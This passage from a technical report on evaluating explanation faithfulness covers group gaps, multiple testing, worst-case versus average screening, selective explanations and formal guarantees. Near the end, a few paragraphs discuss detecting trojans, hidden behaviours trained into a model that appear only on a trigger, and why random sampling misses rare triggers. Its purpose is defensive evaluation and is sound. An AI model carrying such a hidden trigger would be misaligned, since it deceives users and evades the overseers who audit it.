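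Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested this on 32 datasets. They trained three models on each dataset, then sampled up to five inputs per class that all three models classified correctly and up to five per class that all three misclassified. They explained the predictions with LIME, SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time and records the change in output. Their main faithfulness score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how well the attributions track changes in the prediction when features are perturbed. They grouped the results into ten bins by the models' F1-scores. The table below gives each bin equal weight.

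| Method | Mean faithfulness, all models right | Mean faithfulness, all models wrong | Bins in which the wrong group scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.14 | 0.09 | 8 of 10 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.40 | 6 of 10 |
| Feature ablation | 0.88 | 0.87 | 5 of 10 |

Pereira and colleagues conclude that faithfulness tends to be lower on wrong predictions, especially for LIME. The evidence for LIME is suggestive, but the difference reverses in the most accurate bin, where LIME's mean faithfulness is 0.25 on right predictions and 0.50 on wrong ones. Scores for SHAP and feature ablation hardly differ between right and wrong predictions. Feature ablation probably scores so well because it and the metric both work by replacing features. The two groups barely differ for any method on the paper's second faithfulness metric, which removes features in ranked order.

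An evaluator also has to choose the weights of the two groups deliberately. The study draws similar numbers of right and wrong predictions, which is sensible for comparing the groups, but few useful models are wrong half the time. In the bin with F1-scores of 75% to 80%, LIME averages 0.28 on right predictions and 0.11 on wrong ones. Equal weights give a mean of 0.20, while weights of 80% for right predictions and 20% for wrong ones give 0.25. Neither mean covers inputs on which the models disagree, since the study excludes them from both groups.

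In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the responses of models that take both images and text. They measure how the likelihood of the model's own response changes as they remove or restore parts of the input, so an evaluator can compute the score in the same way for right and wrong responses and compare the two. Their method, VTRACE, had the best insertion score of eight methods on the MMStar benchmark, both when the methods ranked only parts of the image (0.600, against 0.563 for the runner-up) and when they ranked image and text together (0.581 against 0.554). The runner-up was a different method each time.

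### Gaps between groups of people

When a model makes decisions about people, differences in faithfulness can be unfair as well as misleading. If a bank's explanations are less faithful for one group of applicants, those applicants are more likely to receive false reasons for a refusal, even if the model itself treats everyone alike.

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) proposes two measures of this kind of unfairness. They use fidelity, which is how closely a simple explanation model reproduces the predictions of the original. The maximum fidelity gap from average compares the overall fidelity $\bar{F}$ with that of the worst-off group, and the mean fidelity gap amongst subgroups averages the differences between groups. With $G$ groups and a fidelity of $F_g$ for group $g$, where higher is better, these are

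$$\Delta_{\max} = \bar{F} - \min_g F_g, \qquad \Delta_{\text{mean}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{g<h}|F_g - F_h|.$$

Suppose three groups have 800, 150 and 50 applicants, and fidelities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70. The overall fidelity is 0.93, so the maximum gap from average is 0.23. The differences between pairs of groups are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.20, with a mean of about 0.17.

The gap from average depends on the relative sizes of the groups because the average does. If the three groups were equally large, the overall fidelity would be 0.85 and the gap would shrink to 0.15, although no applicant's explanation had improved. The mean gap would stay at 0.17, but it can hide one group with very low fidelity among many groups with similar fidelity. The evaluator should therefore also report each group's fidelity and size.

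A group can score lower even when its explanations are no worse. If the model is less confident about one group, comprehensiveness has a lower maximum there, so even perfect explanations will score lower. To check for this, the evaluator can score random explanations within each group. If the random scores differ between groups by about as much as the method's scores do, the gap probably comes from the metric.

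### Stable averages of unstable scores

Individual scores can change between evaluations while their mean stays the same. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues) reports this for automatically written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. One language model describes what a feature responds to, and another scores the description, for instance by using it to predict which texts activate the feature. The researchers varied the procedure in four ways, with four scoring metrics and two models.

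The mean scores were stable, but the list of top-scoring features changed when the researchers used a different collection of texts or a different sample from the same collection. If one feature scores 0.9 and another 0.5, and a new sample reverses their scores, the mean is 0.7 both times. Comparing the descriptions did not reveal this change either. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that choices in the evaluation procedure together caused more variation in the scores than differences between autoencoders did.

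These scores test descriptions of features rather than attributions or circuits, but the finding matters for any search for badly explained groups. If different features score worst each time, there is no fixed set of bad cases to characterise. An evaluator should therefore repeat the scoring and check that mostly the same cases score worst before asking what they have in common.

### Finding the groups

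The safest splits are those the evaluator chooses before seeing any scores. For language tasks, the evaluator might split inputs by template, text length or predicted label. For decisions about people, the splits would include legally protected groups. Splitting by the model's confidence is also useful, because users can see the confidence without knowing the right answer.

A random sample may contain too few inputs from a small group to estimate that group's mean precisely. If a group makes up 5% of the inputs, a random sample of 1,200 contains about 60 inputs from that group, and with a standard deviation of 0.3 the margin of error on the group's mean is about 0.08. The evaluator can instead draw 139 inputs from every group, which gives each group mean a margin of 0.05, and then weight the group means by the shares expected in actual use to get the overall mean.

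The author of *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* suggests measuring how much of the variance a split explains. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of all the scores, this share is

$$\frac{\sum_g w_g(\mu_g - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

For method P, with 10% sarcastic reviews, the numerator is 0.0225. If the variance within each group is 0.0175, the total variance is 0.04 and the split explains 56% of it. This measure is poor at detecting rare groups. If only 1% of the reviews were sarcastic, the same split would explain about 12% of the variance, even though the explanations of sarcastic reviews would be just as bad.

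Splits chosen in advance can miss a group that nobody thought of. The evaluator can instead rescore the lowest-scoring inputs, remove those that scored low by chance, and look for what the rest share. Suppose the evaluator scores 1,200 reviews, examines the worst 60, and notices that 24 of them contain a negation such as "not funny", compared with 120 of all 1,200. The rate of low scores is then 20% (24 of 120) for reviews with a negation and about 3% (36 of 1,080) for the rest. Counting negations in the whole sample is essential because if 40% of all reviews contained one, finding 24 among the worst 60 would be unremarkable.

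A clustering algorithm can search for groups when there are too many inputs to read. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tries this for circuits, though it clusters all the prompts, not just the low-scoring ones. The researchers recorded which connections mattered most on each prompt, grouped prompts with similar patterns, and found a circuit for each group. They compared these circuits with ones found on random groups.

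The clustering worked best on the seven pairs of variants for which neither circuit transferred. It put at least 87% of the prompts into clusters dominated by a single variant, compared with 50% expected from random assignment. The new circuits clearly covered different variants on four of the seven pairs, and the pattern was weaker on a fifth. Random groups showed this separation on two of the seven. On the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also told the algorithm how many variants to look for, which an evaluator with unlabelled prompts would not know. Clusters are therefore best treated as suggestions to test on new inputs.

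### Testing many groups

An evaluator who tries enough splits will eventually find one that looks bad by chance. If 20 independent groups are all equally well explained, and the evaluator tests each at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

In the comments on the forum post, the author warns that testing one hypothesis after another looks like "p-hacking", or repeating an analysis in different ways until a result is statistically significant. Removing inputs from the dataset until the variance is small carries the same risk.

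The simplest remedy is again the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 20 groups, each test uses a level of 0.25% instead of 5%, and the margin on each group's mean grows from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. Keeping the original margin requires about 2.4 times as many inputs per group. The number of tests must include those from every split the evaluator tried, not only the splits in the report.

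Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, as reviews with negations and long reviews do. A permutation test takes the overlap into account:

1. For each group, compute how far its mean lies below the overall mean, divided by its standard error, and record the largest value.
2. Shuffle the scores among the inputs, so that group membership has nothing to do with faithfulness, and find the largest value again.
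3. Repeat the shuffling several thousand times.
4. Treat the worst group as a real finding if its original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

Dividing by the standard error keeps the smallest groups, whose means vary most, from dominating the comparison. If the sample contains several prompts from one template or several scans of one person, the evaluator has to shuffle them as a block.

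Neither correction works if the evaluator invented the groups after reading the low-scoring inputs, because no one can count the groups they would have noticed had the scores been different. They then need new data to test the groups. With 1,200 inputs, an evaluator could search for patterns in 600 and keep the other 600 for testing. If reviews with negations score poorly in the first half, the test on the second half concerns a single group, fixed in advance, and can use the ordinary 5% level. The second half will contain only about 60 such reviews, so the evaluator may want to collect more for the test.

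## When the average should not come first

Screening methods by their mean score can eliminate the one that users need most. Suppose the threshold is 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. A steady method that scores 0.85 on every input fails the screen. An erratic method that scores 1 on nine inputs out of ten and 0 on the tenth has a mean of 0.90 and passes. The second stage would reveal the erratic method's failures, but the evaluator would already have eliminated the steady method.

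Whether this is a mistake depends partly on how the explanations are used. A developer who pools a thousand explanations to learn which words a classifier relies on may do slightly better with the erratic method. A doctor who reads a single explanation about one patient would probably prefer the steady method, because the erratic one has a 10% chance of producing a worthless explanation.

It also depends on how the 0.88 threshold was set. The first-stage rule $\tau = t(1-q)$ derives the threshold from the definition of failure. For scores between 0 and 1, and ignoring sampling error, it rejects only methods that would also fail the second stage. The rule can give 0.88 only if the minimum acceptable score $t$ is at least 0.88. A score of 0.85 is then a failure, so it is correct to reject the steady method. At the 0.40 threshold used earlier, both methods would pass.

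Wrongful rejection happens when the evaluator sets the threshold another way, such as by keeping the three methods with the highest means. It can also happen when scores have no lower limit, as with circuits.

### A method that works only on a rare class

Suppose a classifier labels 2% of chest X-rays as pneumonia. A specialist method scores 0.95 on those images and 0.30 on the rest, so its mean is 0.31. A generalist method scores 0.20 on the pneumonia images and 0.80 on the rest, so its mean is 0.79. Screening out methods with a mean below 0.40 would discard the specialist, although doctors may want explanations mainly for the pneumonia images.

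The specialist fails any test on the whole population, even one that examines the tail first, because it scores below 0.5 on 98% of the images. The generalist's failure rate is only 2%. The problem is the choice of test inputs. If the explanations are for images labelled pneumonia, the evaluator should test the methods on those images, and the specialist will then pass either stage easily. This works because doctors can see the label and know when to use the specialist. A method that was accurate on a class nobody could recognise would be much less useful.

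### The argument for worst-case metrics

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, Anwar and colleagues make a more general case for metrics that "focus on worst-case rather than average-case explanation faithfulness". They call for such metrics when evaluators want explanations to reveal failures that someone has deliberately trained into a model, such as a trojan, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. They suggest finding bad cases by concentrating on high-risk inputs and by using an optimiser to search for changes to an input that make the model contradict its explanation.

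Looking at the tail first helps only with failures common enough to appear in the sample. If one prompt in a million contains a trojan's trigger, a random sample of 1,200 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including it. When the sample misses it, the mean, the spread and the tail would all look fine. An evaluator who fears a trojan therefore has to search for the trigger rather than rely on random sampling.

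uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, take a step in this direction. They test three published circuits, including the one for indirect object identification (IOI). Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for the next word and the circuit's, which is 0 when the two agree exactly and has no upper limit. They combine 1,000 prompts with 1,000 altered prompts, measure the divergence for all million pairs, and examine the worst ones.

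| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a year with a later one | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Documenting Python functions | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The worst pairs show two patterns that an average would have hidden. On IOI, they often involve a romantic object (a kiss or a necklace). Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. On the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one altered prompt, which leads the circuit to predict "file" even when the original prompt does not contain it.

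But the three circuits rank the same in every column, so ranking them by the mean would have given the same order. The IOI circuit's average is also poor. If the divergence uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 5.15 means that the circuit typically gives the model's likely words about 1/170 of the probability that the model gives them. The same circuit looked good when researchers averaged the logit difference recovered. Part of the contrast may come from the test, since the altered prompts could differ in object and place as well as names. Still, the choice of metric seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice between average and tail.

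The paper also gives a way to bound a percentile when the score has no maximum. With 1,049 independent pairs, for example, the sixth-largest divergence is an upper limit on the true 99th percentile, with 95% confidence. The method suits many circuit scores, but the word "adversarial" overstates what it does, because it samples at random and does not search for failures.

### Alternatives to a strict screen

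An evaluator who distrusts a strict screen on the mean has at least four options.

| Alternative | What a pass establishes | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient screen against random explanations | Some information about the model, on average | More methods reach the second stage | Methods that help on very few inputs |
| Joint criterion on mean and tail | An acceptable average and an acceptable tail | A large sample for every candidate | Failures too rare to appear in the sample |
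| Enriched test set | Acceptable scores on the inputs added | Finding or making those inputs | Groups that nobody thought to add |
| Decision on each explanation in use | Better explanations among those shown, if the reliability estimate works | An estimate for every input | Failures on inputs that the estimate treats as safe |

A lenient screen would keep the steady method and still remove many others. Anwar and colleagues note that several popular methods were no better than random baselines, and Basu and Chakraborty found the same for about a third of the combinations they tested. But even a lenient screen can reject a specialist. If a method beats every random explanation on 2% of inputs and is no better than random on the rest, its average win rate is 51%. Distinguishing that from 50% takes about 3,200 inputs.

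A joint criterion has to allow some trade between the mean and the tail. If the evaluator keeps the 0.88 threshold and adds a minimum for the tail, the erratic method fails, but so does the steady one. A weighted score avoids this:

$$J = (1-\lambda)\,\bar{s} + \lambda\,\text{CVaR}_{0.05},$$

where $\text{CVaR}_{0.05}$ is the mean of the worst 5% of scores. The steady method gets 0.85 for any $\lambda$, and the erratic one gets $0.90(1-\lambda)$, so the steady method wins once the tail has a weight above about 0.056. The formula is borrowed from the way investors balance return against risk and is not a standard faithfulness score. The evaluator has to choose $\lambda$ before seeing the results.

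*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes a similar design. It accepts an explanation only under conditions where a lower bound on its faithfulness stays above one threshold and an upper bound on its instability stays below another. The bounds come from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set limits without assuming a particular shape for the distribution. However, the criterion combines faithfulness with stability rather than a mean with a tail.

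The natural remedy for the X-ray problem is to include more images labelled pneumonia in the test set, since a random sample of 300 contains only about six. With 150 images from each class, the specialist's unweighted mean is 0.63 and the generalist's is 0.50, which reverses their ranking. Neither mean is the average to expect in ordinary use, so the evaluator should report the two classes separately.

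Choosing difficult inputs by collecting those on which one method has already failed makes that method look worse than other methods, whose failures nobody collected. It is fairer to choose by a property of the input, such as whether the object in an IOI prompt is romantic. The dataset that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used has only eight possible objects, so adding more would be an easy way to test their explanation.

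### Accepting or withholding single explanations

The erratic method becomes much more attractive if users can recognise its failures. They can then withhold the explanations that score 0, which leaves perfect explanations for 90% of inputs. If they use the steady method for the other 10%, every input gets an explanation and the mean rises to 0.985. Users cannot combine the methods this way if a screen keeps only one of them.

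A faithfulness test needs only the model, the input and the explanation, so one could run it on every explanation before showing it. But each test takes 50 or more extra model runs, which is often too slow, so researchers have looked for signs that an explanation may be unfaithful that take less computation to check.

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) looks for the likely mistakes of a fast explainer, a network trained to predict SHAP-style attributions in a single step. It does this either by training 20 copies and measuring how much they disagree, or by training another network to predict the error. Inputs with high estimated error get a slower explanation, blended with the fast one.

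Keeping only the half of the inputs with the lowest estimated error reduced the mean squared error from 0.014 to 0.003 on census records and from 0.11 to 0.07 on Yelp reviews. The worst explanations on Yelp also improved. After 20% of the inputs had received the blended explanation, the worst 4% of explanations agreed better with the reference than the worst 10% had before. However, the error is the distance from attributions computed with many more model runs. If those attributions are unfaithful on some input, a close copy will be too.

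Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the uncertainty of the model itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, and one way to measure it is by how much the trees in a random forest disagree. Above a chosen level of uncertainty, the system either withholds the explanation or switches to a more thorough method. If the uncertainty estimate takes $m$ model runs, an explanation takes $d$, and the system withholds a share $\nu$, the cost relative to explaining everything is

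$$\frac{m}{d} + (1-\nu).$$

With 50 runs for the estimate, 5,000 for a LIME explanation and half the explanations withheld, the cost is 0.51.

Most of their evidence concerns stability. They added noise to inputs from three datasets and called an explanation stable if its feature ranking correlated at 0.7 or higher with the ranking for the clean input. The first column below follows from their precision and recall figures.

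| Dataset | Stable, all explanations | Stable, after withholding half | Stable explanations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64% | 73.5% | 43% |
| Beans | 81% | 99.6% | 39% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 43% |

Gating works very well on the beans and rice datasets, but it also withholds about two fifths of the good explanations. It did worse on the wine dataset, where withholding half of the LIME explanations for a neural network lowered mean stability from 0.747 to 0.725. Mikriukov and colleagues describe stability here as near-constant and attribute this to a weak uncertainty signal.

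Their evidence on faithfulness is less convincing. They removed the top-ranked features and found that the prediction, measured in log-odds, moved further on inputs with low uncertainty. But a confident prediction starts far from even odds and has more room to fall, so removing almost any features might move it further. Removing random features within each uncertainty group for comparison would show whether this explains the result. They also report that explanations of low-uncertainty inputs concentrate on real features rather than noise, but if the model relies on noise for uncertain inputs, an attribution that highlights the noise is faithful.

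Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, give a reason to expect this approach to fail in some cases. A model that has learned a shortcut can be confident and accurate while relying on the wrong features. They tested how well different signals separate good explanations from bad ones, scoring each signal by the probability that it ranks a random good explanation above a random bad one. Guessing would score 0.5. The model's confidence scored 0.62 on breast cancer records, 0.58 on census records and 0.24 on sleep recordings, so on the sleep data the more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. In a separate study, where people judged explanations of a model that predicts whether a football shot will result in a goal, confidence scored 0.46 and similarity to the training data scored 0.39.

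Their own system, REX, a classifier trained on examples of good and bad explanations, scored 0.67, 0.94 and 0.77 on the three sets of records and 0.64 in the football study. But in the first three tests, "good" means faithful, stable and plausible at once. On the sleep data, a version trained on plausibility alone scored 0.76, almost as high as the full system, so those results are weak evidence about faithfulness. The two studies also measure different kinds of uncertainty, and they don't strictly contradict each other. An evaluator who wants to filter explanations by uncertainty should first check that it predicts the per-sample faithfulness scores on the model in question.

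*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) reverses the problem by letting the user set the fidelity of the explanations directly, using conformal prediction.

Withholding an explanation also requires that the user can do without one. A lender that must give reasons for refusing credit cannot leave them out just because the model was uncertain, but it could switch to a slower method.

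### Guarantees for each input

Formal explanations avoid sampling perturbations altogether. For a model $f$ and an input $x$, a set of features $S$ is a sufficient reason if

$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S.$$

If "superb" were a sufficient reason for labelling a film review positive, no change to the other words could alter the label. That is a very strong claim, since the other words could be changed so that the review says "anything but superb". Weaker definitions of sufficiency replace the other features with fixed reference values, or require only that the prediction stay the same with high probability.

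A proof covers every permitted change, so no unlucky draw of perturbations can hide a failure. The whole input is always a sufficient reason, but people want short explanations, and these can be hard to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree, meaning no known algorithm is fast on every case, and is harder still for neural networks. According to *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025), even getting within a factor of roughly $\sqrt{n}$ of the smallest size, for an input with $n$ features, remains intractable in the worst case.

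Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, make the task easier by considering only inputs within a set distance of $x$ and using tools built to verify a model's robustness. The number of calls to these tools is at most proportional to the number of features. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with each pixel as a feature, could still require about 50,000 proofs for a single explanation.

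Circuits can have guarantees too. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) start with the whole model and try removing one component at a time. They leave a component out if a verifier confirms that the remaining circuit stays within a fixed tolerance of the model on every input in a small region around the chosen images. In tests on four image datasets, circuits found by checking only sampled inputs stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The verified circuits did so in all cases, by construction, and were only slightly larger. The average search time rose from under a second to between 3 and 50 minutes, on models far smaller than current language models.

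Such a proof covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen images. An evaluator still needs a sample, possibly an enriched one, to find out how often the method does well elsewhere. A proof that "superb" is sufficient for the model's output also does not show that it is necessary.

Some certificates concern stability instead. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies that attributions for individual pixels stay the same under small changes to the image. In its tests, deleting the pixels certified for GradCAM lowered the classifier's confidence less than deleting those certified for any other method tested, so a stability certificate cannot replace a faithfulness score. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which certifies the stability of circuits, warns that people may mistake a certified explanation for a complete one.

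### When the mean should still come first

Starting with the mean makes the most sense when there are many candidate methods. Suppose an evaluator has 50 methods and wants to rule out a failure rate of 1%. Testing all 50 at once, with 95% confidence overall and no failures allowed, takes 688 inputs. With 50 comparisons per explanation, that is 1.72 million model runs. Screening the 50 methods by their means on 188 inputs, with five comparisons per explanation, takes 47,000 runs. If five methods survive, testing them on 459 new inputs with 50 comparisons per explanation takes another 115,000. Together, the two stages take about a tenth as many runs as testing all 50 methods at once.

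Most of this saving disappears if the evaluator can drop a method at its first failure. Suppose 45 of the 50 methods fail on a fifth of inputs. Each would be dropped after about five inputs, and the whole test would take roughly 183,000 runs, not much more than starting with the mean. But noise can make an acceptable explanation appear to fail. Suppose a method never really fails, but seven of its 688 explanations are borderline, and each of those has a 20% chance of appearing to fail. The evaluator would then have a 79% chance of rejecting the method. Rescoring each apparent failure prevents most of these mistakes but takes some extra computation.

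A test that allows no failures also brings back the yes-or-no standard that Jacovi and Goldberg criticise. They doubt that explanation methods will meet it soon, if ever. An evaluator who starts with the worst case should therefore set an acceptable failure rate above zero, unless even one failure would be intolerable.

Starting with the mean is sensible when comparing 50 ways of explaining a sentiment classifier, scored between 0 and 1 on reviews like those in actual use, provided the evaluator bases the threshold on the definition of failure. The mean should not come first when the evaluator keeps only the methods with the highest means, when the score has no lower limit, or when the inputs that matter are rare in the test set. A hospital choosing among three methods has little reason to screen them, since it can measure the tail of each method's scores on the images its doctors will ask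 about. A team looking for a trojan should begin by searching for inputs that break the explanation, because statistics from a random sample are unlikely to reveal them.
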